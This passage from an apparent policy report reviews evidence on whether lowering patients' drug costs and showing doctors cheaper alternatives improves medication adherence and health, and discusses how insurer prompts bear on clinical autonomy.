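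*Cost-Related Medication Nonadherence After the Inflation Reduction Act* (Marinacci, Mein and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, found a larger effect in a different population. It compared 1,454 Medicare members aged 62 to 67 with 3,797 privately insured people of similar age. Cost-related nonadherence among the Medicare members fell by 4.9 points relative to the comparison group, and by 7.8 points among those with several chronic conditions. Part of the difference comes from a rise in nonadherence of more than 2 points among the privately insured over the same period, according to Harvard Gazette's *Federal drug price reforms are working, finds study* (2026). The researchers found no clear change in financial strain from health costs.

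These results are encouraging for the first step, but they are self-reported. People can report missing fewer doses because of cost and still miss doses for other reasons.

### Whether taking more makes patients healthier

The main outcome of MI FREEE, which Choudhry and colleagues chose in advance, was the first readmission for a heart attack, unstable angina, stroke or heart failure, or for a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. There were 17.6 such events per 100 patient-years with free drugs and 18.8 with usual coverage. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.04. Because that interval includes 1, the difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant.

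The secondary results were more favorable to free drugs. When procedures were excluded, there were 11.0 first events per 100 patient-years with free drugs and 12.8 with usual coverage (hazard ratio 0.86, interval 0.74 to 0.99), so about 56 patients would need free drugs for a year to prevent one first event. The stroke rate was 31% lower with free drugs, while the procedure rate was about the same in both groups. The researchers planned the main secondary analyses in advance, which makes them more credible than results found by searching the data afterward. But the trial missed its main outcome, which weakens the evidence from its secondary ones, and the interval for first events only just excludes no effect.

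Free drugs did not clearly raise total costs either. Average total spending was $66,008 per patient with free drugs and $71,778 without, but the interval for the ratio ran from 0.50 to 1.56, which is too wide to show whether the insurer saved or lost money overall.

The results differed by race. Aetna had self-reported race or ethnicity for 2,387 of the patients. Choudhry, Bykov and colleagues (2014), in *Eliminating Medication Copayments Reduces Disparities In Cardiovascular Care*, found that free drugs reduced the main outcome by 35% among the 531 nonwhite patients (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.44 to 0.97) but made almost no difference among white patients (0.97, interval 0.78 to 1.21). The proportion of patients who were fully adherent to all three types of drug rose from 5.5% to 12.3% among nonwhite patients and from 9.7% to 12.9% among white patients.

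The researchers' explanation is that nonwhite patients started with lower adherence and a higher risk of another event, so the same improvement in adherence prevented more events. That is plausible, but the finding needs its own trial. Only 41% of patients had reported their race, and the result for the 183 black patients was too imprecise to show an effect (0.76, interval 0.40 to 1.45). The reported 70% drop in total spending among nonwhite patients, from $119,887 to $37,198, deserves even more caution. Spending in the full trial had a standard deviation about nine times its average, so a few patients with extremely high spending could account for much of the difference.

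There was no significant reduction in the main outcome of ACCESS, which combined death, heart attack, stroke, procedures and hospital stays for heart disease (rate ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.07). *Eliminating Medication Copayments for Low-Income Older Adults at High Cardiovascular Risk* also reports no significant change in deaths, quality of life or total health costs.

Taking more medicine can also cause harm. AJMC (2026) reported that episodes of low blood sugar, a known danger of insulin, increased after Medicare capped insulin copayments. Patients may need closer monitoring when some drugs become cheaper.

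### What happened when the price jumped

The strongest evidence linking drug prices to deaths comes from an accident in the design of Medicare's drug benefit. In 2008, patients in the standard plan met a deductible, then paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until total spending, including the plan's share, reached $2,510. After that, they paid the full price until their spending was far higher. The $2,510 limit was the same in a person's first year no matter which month they joined. Most people join around the month they turn 65, so someone with a February birthday had to spread the $2,510 over 11 months, at $228 a month, while someone with a September birthday had $628 a month for four months.

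Birth month therefore set people's first-year budgets almost at random. Chandra and colleagues used records of 358,706 people who joined between 2007 and 2012. They focused on 96,849 whose early spending was high enough that they would probably reach the limit if they joined early in the year but not if they joined late. By December, 34.9% of the February joiners in this group were paying full price, compared with 0.6% of the September joiners. The February joiners also collected 25.5 fewer days of medicine that month, totaled across all their drugs.

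For each $100 reduction in the monthly budget, the December death rate rose by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9%, from about 118 to about 134 deaths per 100,000 people. The $100 is total drug spending, not the patient's own payment. A patient who buys $100 of drugs after reaching the limit pays $100 instead of $25, which is $75 more.

The standard error implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.032 points, so the true effect could be tiny or twice as large. Several checks make it hard to explain the result by anything other than the price:

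- Among the 70% of people who spent the least, and whose prices hardly varied with birth month, the researchers found no significant effect on deaths.
- Among the 3% who spent the most, the pattern reversed. Those who joined early could spend their way through the full-price stage and reach a stage where they paid almost nothing.
- The difference in deaths was significant only in December, when the gap in drug use was largest, and disappeared after prices reset in January.
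- It was also clear only in the years before 2011, when Medicare began to reduce the full-price payments.

The researchers also repeated the calculation in similar groups whose budgets did not depend on birth month. The original effect was larger than 527 of the 541 estimates from these groups. The published version, *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024), reports the same effect and places it at the 97.8th percentile of 544 comparisons.

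Chandra and colleagues argue that missing even a few weeks of a drug for a chronic disease can be deadly, because the body adapts to some drugs and stopping them suddenly is worse than never having taken them. They cite a small 1975 trial in which doctors alternated the heart drug propranolol with a placebo in 20 patients. Ten had serious heart problems, including six heart attacks or deaths, all during the placebo weeks. Evidence on statins and several other common drugs points to similar dangers.

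The researchers trained a model on insurance records to predict who would have a heart attack or stroke, and found that the patients at highest risk cut back the most on heart drugs. For each $100 lost from the monthly budget, the highest-risk third collected 2.46 fewer days of heart drugs in December, compared with 0.60 fewer among the rest. The pattern was similar in rich and poor areas. In a separate survey of 200 older patients, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

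A model that ranks drugs by their contribution to cost can miss patients who stop taking a drug they need, because some of those drugs are cheap. An insurer would come closer to the benefit that Lumiata promised by predicting which patients would be harmed by stopping a drug and checking which of them have stopped collecting it.

### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their headline results suggest. The confidence intervals for the main outcomes of MI FREEE and ACCESS each include both no effect and a 10% reduction in events. Neither trial had enough events to distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit. The Medicare study had far more people and a much sharper price change.

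The size of the price change is an obvious reason for different results. A study of Medicare's later yearly cap, summarised by the doctors' reference service epocrates, found that use of drugs costing more than $7,000 a month rose 22.7% relative to commercial insurance, with no significant change for cheaper drugs. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Part D Spending Caps Associated With Increased Medication Usage* instead reports increases at every price level, from 4.1% for low-cost drugs to 35.9% for the most expensive. In both accounts, use rose most for the most expensive drugs. But Choudhry and colleagues found no sign that patients with higher copayments gained more from free drugs, so the effect may not grow steadily with the saving.

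The effect of lower out-of-pocket costs also depends on how adherent patients already are. In MI FREEE, 32% of patients with usual coverage were fully adherent to statins, while 69% of the ACCESS comparison group met that trial's standard for adherence. The two trials may have defined adherence differently, but the Canadian patients in ACCESS probably had less room to improve. Low income should make people more sensitive to price, which fits the drop in skipped doses among those newly eligible for Medicare subsidies. Income can't fully explain the differences between studies, though, because everyone in ACCESS had a low income and adherence rose by only 3 percentage points.

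Stopping a drug suddenly may also be more dangerous than taking it inconsistently for a long time. The Medicare patients went from paying a quarter of the price to paying all of it, and many seem to have stopped filling prescriptions until January. Patients in the two trials had steady copayments, and free drugs made them take their medication somewhat more consistently. The 13.9% figure therefore does not show that every $100 discount would prevent that many deaths.

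People miss medicines for many reasons unrelated to money. They forget, dislike side effects, doubt that they need the drug or cannot easily get to the pharmacy. Baker-Goering and her co-authors found that patients paid an average of only $76 a year for the equivalent of 13 monthly supplies of blood pressure drugs, or about $6 each. A cheaper drug cannot do much to improve adherence for someone who already pays that little. They also cite estimates that only 40% to 74% of people treated for high blood pressure take their drugs as prescribed.

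### From free drugs to cheaper drugs

The copayment trials are often the best evidence available, but their patients kept the drugs their doctors had chosen and paid nothing for them. Under Lumiata's proposal, a patient who switches gets a new drug and, under some plans, pays as much as before.

In MI FREEE, the insurer's average drug spending per patient rose from $3,921 to $4,847, while patients' own spending on drugs fell from $1,164 to $802. Any saving for the insurer had to come from fewer hospital stays, which the trial could not confirm. Lumiata proposes that the insurer save on the drug itself, and expects adherence to improve as well. The trial supports the idea that insurers can improve adherence by paying more of the bill, but it did not test whether they can do so while paying less.

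The trials also studied drugs known to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so better adherence was clearly desirable. A list of drugs that raise predicted cost would include drugs with large and small benefits, and patients would gain little from better adherence to those with small benefits.

Switching can itself reduce adherence, as the studies of biosimilars and of pills that changed colour suggested, and this can cancel the gain from a lower price. As a rough calculation, suppose patients have a drug on 49% of days, as in MI FREEE, and a lower price raises this to 55% for those who accept the switch. If the switch causes more than 11% of patients to stop completely, average adherence falls. If the lower price adds only 2 percentage points, average adherence falls when more than about 4% of patients, or one in 25, stop.

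The evidence applies best to new prescriptions. Reynolds and colleagues compared people who started on similar drugs at different prices, so their results support choosing the cheaper of two equally good drugs when treatment begins. Patients then save from the first purchase, when some would otherwise leave the pharmacy without the drug.

The Medicare study also supports switching to cheaper drugs, because the $2,510 limit counted total drug spending. A drug priced at $300 a month reached the limit in less than nine months, while a $30 equivalent would have used only a small part of it, so switching early in the year would have kept the patient from reaching the price jump. Medicare has since closed that gap, but patients with private insurance and a large deductible still face the full price every January. Among them, those who take a valuable heart drug and have a high risk of a heart attack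 have the most to gain from a cheaper equivalent.

An insurer could strengthen the case by waiving the copayment on the cheaper drug, as in the earlier flat-copayment example. Patients would then pay nothing for it, like those in MI FREEE, but it would still be uncertain whether the switch itself discouraged them from taking the drug. Trials of cost prompts can help answer this if they measure whether patients collect the cheaper drug.

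## What happened when doctors were shown cheaper options

The fifth premise of the win-win argument is that doctors who receive a prompt will switch the right patients. *Giving formulary and drug cost information to providers* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of 247 primary care physicians in Hawaii. Nearly all wanted to help patients with drug costs, but nine in ten said that the difficulty of finding out prices prevented them. A doctor may deal with ten or more health plans, each with its own list of covered drugs and copayments.

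Hospitals install real-time prescription benefit tools to fill this gap, and several large studies have measured the results. For a tool's prompt to improve adherence, the doctor has to see and accept it, the patient's price has to fall, and the patient has to collect the drug and keep taking it. Most of the studies measure only some of these steps.

### How a price prompt works

The steps vary a little between hospitals. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which Fitts, Teare and Nelson (2024), in *Price transparency at the point of prescribing with real-time prescription benefits*, describe in detail, they are roughly these:

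1. Staff check the patient's drug coverage electronically when the visit begins, which identifies the PBM.
2. The doctor enters the drug and the pharmacy in the medical record.
3. The record system sends these details to the PBM.
4. The PBM returns the patient's estimated price, cheaper alternatives, and any need for prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before it will pay.
5. The record system compares the possible saving with a minimum that the hospital has set.
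6. If the saving is large enough, or the drug needs prior authorisation, an alert appears when the doctor signs the prescription. It lists up to three alternatives.
7. The doctor chooses an alternative, applies for authorisation or keeps the original order.

Doctors now see prices specific to the patient. Anna Sinaiko, a health economist at Harvard, said in Healio's *Showing prescribers a medication's cost could help them save patients money* (2023) that doctors had previously seen only symbols or colours marking drugs as more or less expensive.

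Vanderbilt's doctors wrote 2.1 million prescriptions between March 2022 and March 2023. PBMs responded to 88% of the queries but gave a price in only 78% of those responses, so doctors could see a price for about 69% of prescriptions. Some PBMs did not take part, and some replies arrived too late. Alerts appeared for 4.7% of the prescriptions that got a response.

The minimum saving needed to trigger an alert strongly affects how many alerts doctors see. Vanderbilt began with $2 a day because doctors feared too many interruptions, and later required only 20 cents a day and more than $10 per purchase. NYU Langone required a saving of only 10 cents a day on a prescription that would cost the patient at least $5.

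### The trial at NYU Langone

NYU Langone randomly assigned its outpatient practices to show the alerts or not. In the practices without alerts, the software ran the same checks in the background, but the hospital had set the minimum saving for an alert so high that none appeared. The researchers could therefore compare prescriptions that triggered an alert in one group with prescriptions in the other group that would have triggered one.

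*Effects of real-time prescription benefit recommendations on patient out-of-pocket costs* (Desai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results, for January to July 2021. Of 867,757 prescriptions, 36,419 (4.2%) had a cheaper alternative. For these, patients' average cost for a 30-day supply was $39.90 in the practices with alerts and $67.80 in the others. Much of that gap probably came from differences between the two groups of practices, such as their mix of specialists. After adjustment, the alerts lowered out-of-pocket costs by 11.2% (confidence interval 6.4% to 15.7%), or about $7.60 a month on a $67.80 prescription. In expensive drug classes the reduction was 38.9%.

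Some of the saving did not require a different drug. Doctors in the group with alerts sent 9.6% of prescriptions to mail-order pharmacies, compared with 7.6% in the other group. Changing only the pharmacy avoids the clinical risk of a new medicine.

These results support the link between the prompt and a lower price. In August 2026, Ying and colleagues published an analysis of the next step, whether patients collected the drug. They extended the study period to the end of 2021 and matched orders to pharmacy records. They excluded the two-thirds of orders that had no cheaper alternative, and another 22.1% because the tool's database had no match for the patient or PBM. Removing patients who never appeared in the pharmacy records left 38,289 orders.

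| Average out-of-pocket cost in the drug class, for 30 days | Orders | Filled, with alerts | Filled, without alerts | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $120.83 | 1,814 | 49% | 33% | +14.5 (8.4 to 20.6) |
| $50.11 to $120.83 | 6,798 | 47% | 46% | +2.8 (−1.1 to 6.7) |
| $22.60 to $50.10 | 10,924 | 52% | 54% | +0.5 (−2.8 to 3.8) |
| Under $22.60 | 18,753 | 59% | 61% | −0.6 (−3.9 to 2.7) |
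| All classes | 38,289 | 55% | 54% | +1.2 (−1.3 to 3.7) |

Overall, the alerts made no clear difference to whether patients collected their drugs. Collection rose only for the most expensive quarter of drug classes, which included HIV drugs, migraine drugs and some antibiotics. The increase was largest in the poorest areas that the health system serves, where the median household income was $75,340 or less. Patients there filled 27% of orders for these drugs without alerts and 49% with them, an adjusted increase of 30.3 percentage points (19.5 to 41.1). In the richest areas the increase was 1 point and could easily be due to chance.

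The trial's protocol did not include this outcome, so the analysis was post hoc. The researchers also divided the orders by cost, income, insurance and type of pharmacy, which made it more likely that some group would show a large effect by chance. They call the subgroup results exploratory. Still, the gain in the most expensive classes is probably not just chance. Its confidence interval is far from zero, and the alerts had lowered prices most in expensive classes, where one would therefore expect more patients to collect their drugs. Among orders that did not qualify for an alert, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of practices.

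The size of the gain in the poorest areas is harder to believe. The 30.3 points are an average over all orders in the group, including those where the doctor ignored the alert. If doctors accepted a third of the suggestions, as they did at Vanderbilt, and the alerts worked only through those switches, the fill rate for the switched patients would have had to rise by about 90 points from 27%, which is impossible. Doctors may have accepted far more suggestions for expensive drugs, or an alert may have led them to talk about cost and find the patient help even when they kept the original order. If neither happened, the estimate is too high, as striking results in small subgroups often are.

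Even if the 14.5-point gain in the most expensive classes is accurate, it benefits few people. Those classes made up 1,814 of the 38,289 orders, or 4.7%, so the gain adds only about 0.7 points overall. Across all 60,000 orders that qualified for an alert, that is roughly 400 extra prescriptions filled, out of 1.4 million written. Those 400 could matter a great deal to the patients concerned, particularly if the drug treats HIV. But the analysis measured whether patients filled their prescriptions, not whether they were still taking the drug months later.

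Surescripts, the company behind the NYU Langone software, has reported much larger effects. American Action Forum, a policy institute, cites the company's figures of $82 saved per prescription and fill rates 8.1 percentage points higher when the tool presents cheaper alternatives. Ying and colleagues found an increase in fill rates of 1.2 points for the same company's tool, with an upper limit of 3.7. Randomisation probably explains the difference, because it avoids comparing doctors and patients who welcome a cheaper drug with everyone else.

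### How often doctors accept a suggestion

Sinaiko and her colleagues studied 889 clinicians at the University of Colorado's health system who wrote nearly 1.9 million medication orders between 2019 and 2022. According to The Hospitalist, a price estimate appeared for 9.7% of the orders, and clinicians changed 12.3% of those orders after seeing it. They changed 14% when the patient could save at least $5 and about one in six when the patient could save $20 or more. Clinicians could also click a button to see a price before ordering, but they requested fewer than 1% of the estimates this way.

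Clinicians changed orders more often when the patient would save more, so they seem to take the patient's cost into account. The rate of changes rose slowly with the saving, though, and five in six orders stayed the same even when a change would have saved the patient $20. The study describes what clinicians did after seeing a price, and some of them might have changed the order anyway.

Vanderbilt's doctors chose an alternative in response to 32% of alerts. The rate may differ from Colorado's partly because Colorado's system offered alternatives that were as little as 15 cents cheaper. Fitts and colleagues also think their doctors became less willing to switch once the hospital lowered the minimum saving and the typical saving shrank.

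Insurance coverage mattered more than any other factor measured. The odds that a doctor would accept an alternative were ten times as high when the patient's plan did not cover the original drug, and 2.5 times as high when the original needed prior authorisation. Switching in these cases spares the patient a refusal at the pharmacy and the clinic a form. An insurer can therefore shift prescriptions to another drug by making the expensive one harder to prescribe, whether or not the patient saves money. The median saving on an accepted alternative was $8.02 a month. A few large savings raised the average to $27.77, and at least a quarter of accepted switches saved the patient nothing.

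When the doctor chose an alternative, patients at Vanderbilt filled the prescription 68% of the time, compared with 59% when the doctor kept the original. Lumiata's team hoped for an adherence gain like this, but the switches weren't randomised, so they may not have caused it. A doctor who talks to patients about cost may be more likely both to accept an alert and to prescribe something the patient intends to collect. The comparison also includes only patients who came back for another visit, who are probably more conscientious than most. The randomised result from NYU Langone is a better guide, and it is much smaller.

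The most recent figures are lower than Vanderbilt's. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Will PBMs' TrumpRx Price Pledge Reach Prescribers?* (2026) cites a study by Klebanoff and colleagues in which doctors accepted 11% of suggested changes, and another by Kane and colleagues in which doctors opened the tool in 1.3% to 13.5% of encounters. Adam Colborn of the Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy told the magazine that the tools reduce patients' costs when doctors use them, "but doctors rarely use them".

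Refusing a suggestion can be the right decision. Sinaiko told The Hospitalist that clinicians may be tired of alerts or distrust the estimate, but they may also discuss the change with the patient and decide against it for reasons other than cost. Her team did not assess whether the cheaper drugs suited individual patients. The Vanderbilt data fit both explanations. Doctors were less likely to accept an alternative for patients who already took many medicines, which is reasonable caution because a new drug carries a higher risk of interactions for them. But nurse practitioners and physician assistants also accepted fewer alternatives than physicians, while doctors in training accepted more, and differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of this variation.

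Premise five requires doctors to switch the right patients, and we can't tell from an acceptance rate whether they did. Someone would have to review the charts of patients whose doctors accepted the cheaper drug and of those whose doctors refused it, and count the good and bad decisions in each group.

### What happened across a whole insurer

In March 2019 a national supplier of medical record software introduced one of these tools. *Prescription Use and Spending After the Introduction of a Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool* (Zink, Wehrly and colleagues, 2025) compares how drug spending changed from 2018 to 2020 for patients of practices that had the tool and patients of practices that did not. The study covered 2,805,060 people in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Humana, a large Medicare insurer, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.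 The result is more credible because an insurer might have hoped for a different one.

Spending did not change noticeably in the first year. Patients' out-of-pocket spending rose by an estimated 1.2% (confidence interval from a 0.7% fall to a 3.0% rise) and total drug spending by 0.5% (from a 0.2% fall to a 1.2% rise). The number of prescriptions filled stayed the same. The researchers found a small but statistically significant change in spending on cholesterol drugs, according to Drug Topics' *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tools Must Be Improved for Patients, Payers* (2025), but they concluded that doctors had probably underused the tool.

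The result is less at odds with the NYU Langone trial than it seems. In that trial, the alerts cut costs by 11.2% on the 4.2% of prescriptions that had an alternative. Over all prescriptions, that is a saving of about 0.5% if those prescriptions cost patients about as much as the rest, or a little under 1% if they cost twice as much. The same percentage savings would have lowered the Medicare members' average monthly payment of $29 by roughly 15 to 30 cents, and the study could barely have distinguished a 15-cent drop from zero. The Medicare study therefore shows that an insurer should not expect the alerts, at least as doctors used them in 2019, to noticeably reduce its total drug spending, though they may still save money for the patients who get one.

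Adoption has grown since then. Two-thirds of American hospitals now have a tool, according to Ying and colleagues, and Medicare requires its drug plans to connect to at least one. Pharmaceutical Commerce reports that 55% of hospitals used theirs for all or nearly all insurance plans in 2025, and that some employers do not opt in. A federal rule issued that year requires the record systems most doctors use to show a drug's estimated price, according to a health department official writing in Washington Examiner's *First insulin, now everything*. These rules ensure that a price is available, but the Medicare study suggests that this was not enough.

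The tools will also soon show cash prices. In August 2026 a group of PBMs agreed to display prices from TrumpRx, a government website that lists discounted drugs, next to the price under the patient's insurance. Revell (2026) counted nine companies in *Major PBMs to boost prescription drug price transparency through TrumpRx*, and Pharmaceutical Commerce counted ten a week later. A cash purchase doesn't count toward the patient's deductible, which can make the lower price a bad deal. In the earlier example, Jane paid $1,920 a year through her insurance for a drug that costs $300 a month. If the tool showed her doctor a cash price of $250 and she paid it, she would save $50 in January. But paying cash all year would cost her $3,000, and her insurer would pay nothing instead of $1,680.

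### The Quebec trial

NYU Langone's trial did not follow patients after they collected a drug, but an earlier trial in Quebec did. *What is in your wallet?* (Tamblyn, Winslade and colleagues, 2018) studied 76 primary care doctors in Montreal and Quebec City. Their electronic prescribing system received each patient's coverage, past prescriptions and medical visits from the province's insurance claims, and its prompts used these records. This setup is closer to Lumiata's than those in the American studies.

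The researchers chose high blood pressure without complications because trials had found several kinds of drug equally effective, but the drugs differed greatly in price. Thiazide diuretics, old drugs that make the body shed salt and water, were the cheapest. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw a window whenever they were about to start a patient on a blood pressure drug other than a thiazide. The window showed the patient's yearly cost for that drug and for the recommended alternative, and let the doctor switch with a click. Doctors who kept their first choice had to record a reason. The trial followed 3,592 patients between 2009 and 2015.

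Among patients new to treatment, 26.6% of those whose doctors saw the window started on a diuretic, compared with 19.8% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of starting on a diuretic were 65% higher for patients whose doctors saw the window. The window changed what doctors prescribed, but about three-quarters of the new patients whose doctors saw it still started on something else.

The prompts did not significantly increase patients' supply of medicine or reduce what they paid. In the year after the prescription, new patients in the prompted group had a supply of their medicine on 57.7% of days, compared with 52.8% for the others, but the adjusted difference was only 1.7 points (confidence interval −6.9 to 10.4). Patients in the prompted group paid CA$262 a year for their blood pressure drugs, and the others paid CA$253.

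Tamblyn and colleagues looked for the reason in the pharmacy records and found that more patients in the prompted group had other kinds of blood pressure drugs added to their diuretic during the year. Someone who starts on the cheapest drug and then needs a second may pay as much as someone who needs only one expensive drug. A prompt that compares the prices of two first prescriptions doesn't account for this, and an insurer that counts its savings on the day of the switch will overstate them.

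The insurance rules limited how much patients could save. Patients paid the first CA$16.50 of their drug costs each month and 25% of the rest, or roughly CA$21.60 on an average prescription of about CA$37. If a diuretic had cost CA$20 (an invented price), the patient would have paid about CA$17.40 and saved CA$4.20 a month, while the insurer saved CA$12.80. Only about seven more patients in every hundred started on a diuretic because of the prompt, so the average saving across the whole group would be about CA$3.50 per patient per year. The trial could not have detected a difference below about CA$13. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a large price cut would have improved adherence, a question that the trials of free medicines answer better.

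Doctors in the trial said informally that they would have preferred prices for more than one suitable drug, so they could use their own judgement. A later experiment suggests this would have helped. Researchers gave 402 American primary care physicians written clinical scenarios with a prompt that suggested better-supported treatments. Medical Economics (2025) reports that physicians chose an alternative 62% of the time when the prompt offered two or more, and 44% when it offered one. Offering more than two made no further difference. The scenarios involved imaginary patients and concerned quality of care rather than price, so the gap may be smaller in a busy clinic, but adding a second alternative costs almost nothing.

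More options would not have persuaded every doctor. In interviews, doctors in the Quebec group who seldom prescribed diuretics said they thought the drugs worked less well and had more side effects, and these doctors relied more on their own experience than on trials. A lower price is unlikely to persuade a doctor who believes the cheaper drug is worse. The official guidelines also changed to accept several other kinds of drug as a first choice. Doctors with less than 15 years in practice responded most, although the estimate for them is extremely imprecise, with odds between 1.5 and 77 times higher.

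### When only the insurer gains

Tseng and colleagues studied a simpler kind of prompt, a free guide to what six health plans covered and charged for drugs for 16 common conditions. They offered it to Hawaii's primary care doctors from 2006, on paper and online. They then compared 5,883 people with diabetes in one large plan by whether their main doctor had signed up for it.

Between 2007 and 2009, total drug costs rose by $584 a year for patients whose doctors had the guide and by $792 for the others. Almost all of the $208 difference went to the insurer. Patients' own payments rose by $31 with the guide and $41 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The amount of medicine they collected rose about equally in both groups, and the saving did not come from a shift to generics either. The saving surprised the researchers because the guide listed only copayments, not full prices.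 They suspect that the guide worked by highlighting drugs with low copayments under all six plans, which may also have been the ones that insurers could buy for less.

The doctors chose whether to sign up, and those who did already prescribed more generics, so the guide may not have caused the savings. But the win-win argument doesn't account for this outcome, in which the insurer spent less while patients paid about as much and took about as much medicine as before.

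*Impact of a real-time prescription benefit on adherence and utilization* (Swart, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found more days with medicine and lower drug costs among patients whose doctors used a real-time tool. It matched 1,302 of these patients, all starting diabetes treatment, to 1,302 people of the same age and sex whose doctors did not use the tool. Over a year, the first group had medicine on 71.4% of days and the second on 68.7%. The first group's diabetes drugs cost the plan $81.69 less per month and the patients $9.71 less.

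Both sides saved money, though patients received only about a tenth of the saving. There is also reason to doubt that the tool produced the saving. Generics made up 60.1% of prescriptions in the first group and 44.9% in the second. Studies have found that real-time tools suggest an alternative for only 4% or 5% of prescriptions, and that doctors accept fewer than half of those suggestions. Diabetes may have more cheaper options than other conditions, but a tool of this kind could not plausibly create a 15-point gap. Doctors who used the tool probably already favoured generics, which may explain much of the difference in cost and perhaps in adherence.

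### What these studies leave open about Lumiata's proposal

All of the real-time tools start from the patient's price and show no cost alert when the patient would save nothing, so they leave out most cases in which the insurer would keep the whole saving. Lumiata proposed to start from attributions in a model of total cost, which does not filter out these cases. An insurer that sent prompts on that basis would reach patients whom the real-time tools are designed to skip. The NYU Langone results give no reason to think those patients would collect more of their medicine, because their price would not change.

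None of these studies used attributions to choose the drug or the patient. They show how doctors react to a named alternative with a price beside it. That reaction may not depend much on how the insurer found the case, so the acceptance rates of 11% to 32% are a reasonable first guess for Lumiata's version too. The savings and the increase in filled prescriptions are less reliable guides, since they depend on which cases the software picks.

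Real-time alerts appear while the doctor is writing a prescription, but an insurer working from past claims would write to the doctor about drugs the patient already takes. An opinion article in MedCity News (2022) counts this as an advantage for the insurer, because doctors seldom change a long-term medicine even when its price or coverage changes, and real-time tools do not catch refills. Money might be saved on these long-term medicines, but they are also the ones doctors are least willing to switch, and the clinical case for switching them is weakest.

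The Quebec trial comes closest to a randomised test of such messages. When a prompted doctor renewed a blood pressure drug for a patient already on treatment, a window showed what the patient was paying and how much a diuretic would save per year. Prompted doctors switched 15.5% of these patients, compared with 15.3% in the group without prompts. Older patients were less likely to change, and Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that some had already tried diuretics without success or had turned the change down. These doctors had the patient's record open and needed one click to accept. A fax that arrives when the patient is at home takes more work to act on and gives the doctor less information. A telephone call from a pharmacist may do better, but Prime Therapeutics counted only the successes from its calls.

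When a doctor using the Quebec system declined a switch, they gave a reason, and the system stopped prompting them about it. An insurer could copy this feature whatever method it uses to find cases, and the reasons would fill some of the gaps in its claims data.

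## Clinical autonomy and the insurer's influence

When software shows doctors a cheaper drug, most of them keep their original choice. The sixth premise of the win-win argument is that it is acceptable for an insurer to use patients' records and its influence over doctors to change such choices. Whether the influence is acceptable depends partly on the purpose of doctors' freedom to choose.

Clinical autonomy is a doctor's freedom to choose treatment by professional judgement in the patient's interest. Patient autonomy is the patient's right to decide about their care, including whether to take a drug at all. Protecting clinical autonomy does not necessarily protect patient autonomy. For example, a doctor who prescribes a $300 drug without mentioning a $30 equivalent is choosing freely but giving the patient no say in the choice.

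Doctors have clinical autonomy because they know the patient and are responsible for the result, so it does not entitle them to prescribe out of habit. Under the *ACP Ethics Manual* (Bledsoe and Snyder Sulmasy, 2019), doctors should recommend what fits the evidence and the patient's needs, values and preferences. The manual sets out the standards of the American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for specialists in internal medicine, which reissued it in 2025.

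An insurer can interfere with clinical autonomy by removing options, as when it refuses to cover a drug. It can also leave every option open but influence the doctor's choice with something unrelated to the patient, such as a $100 payment. A measure can interfere mildly in one of these ways and seriously in the other.

### From information to refusal

The table orders an insurer's usual methods by how hard they make it for a doctor to keep the original drug.

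| Method | What happens | What the doctor must do to keep the original drug |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A message gives the price of the drug and of an alternative | Nothing |
| Default or other nudge | The software preselects the cheaper drug | Notice the selection and change it |
| Repeated request | The insurer faxes or telephones until it gets an answer | Answer, perhaps several times |
| Payment for switching | The doctor earns money when patients change drugs | Give up the money |
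| Prior authorisation | The insurer pays only after it has approved the drug | Fill in forms and wait |
| Refusal to cover | The insurer does not pay | Win an appeal, or ask the patient to pay the full price |

Harrison and Patel (2020), in *Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care*, discuss nudges, a milder method, which they define as small changes in how options appear that influence people without restricting their choice. When one health system changed its software to prescribe the generic unless the doctor opted out, the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. The brand-name share fell by more than 90%, although any doctor could still have prescribed a brand-name drug.

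The figures could mean that the doctors did not care which version they ordered, or that some did care but failed to notice the change. The difference seldom matters with a generic, but a doctor who has chosen a spray inhaler for a patient with weak lungs might sign for a powder without noticing. Harrison and Patel recommend defaults only where doctors and patients have weak preferences and guidelines clearly support the preselected option, a standard that few swaps between different drugs meet.

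A method that barely constrains doctors can therefore greatly change what they do. *"Nudge" in the clinical consultation* describes this as a gap between nominal and effective freedom of choice, because people may leave a scheme that enrols them automatically, but few do. The philosopher Jonathan Gingerich argues that the moral problem is concealment, since people who cannot easily detect that somebody has arranged their choices cannot object or vote to change the arrangement. Showing doctors a message with a price in it avoids this problem, which arises when a drug menu is silently reordered.

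Lumiata's proposal, as written, belongs in the top row of the table, because the insurer would name an alternative and the doctor could ignore it. Several design choices would move it down the table. Ambetter's sample form asks the doctor to tick a box before anything changes, but if the insurer took silence as agreement, switching would become the default. Asking doctors to give a reason for their choice also adds some pressure. Leaders at seven sites in the University of Pennsylvania's health system wanted doctors to prescribe the bone drug zoledronate, which cost $215 a year, instead of denosumab, which cost $26,000 a year. Harrison and Patel report that endorsement by the leaders and regular feedback raised the probability of a zoledronate prescription by 26% compared with usual care. Where doctors also had to justify denosumab to the pharmacy, the probability rose by 44.9%. The analysis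 was retrospective, so other differences between the practices may explain part of the gap.

The consequences of declining an insurer's suggestion matter more than how the suggestion is worded. If doctors know that the insurer will demand prior authorisation when they decline, the suggestion is a warning. Some insurers already send doctors "report cards" on their prescribing, according to The New York Sun's *Insurers Pay Doctors To Push Generic Drugs*, and an insurer could easily include how often each doctor accepts its suggestions.

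If a cost model chooses the cases, doctors who treat the sickest patients would receive the most messages, because those patients have the highest predicted costs. If anyone counted refusals, these doctors would also appear to refuse the most. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, says in *Professionalism in Health Care Systems* that such tools should not discourage doctors from treating patients with conditions that are difficult to manage. An insurer could meet that requirement by not counting refusals.

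### Why doctors should hear about cost

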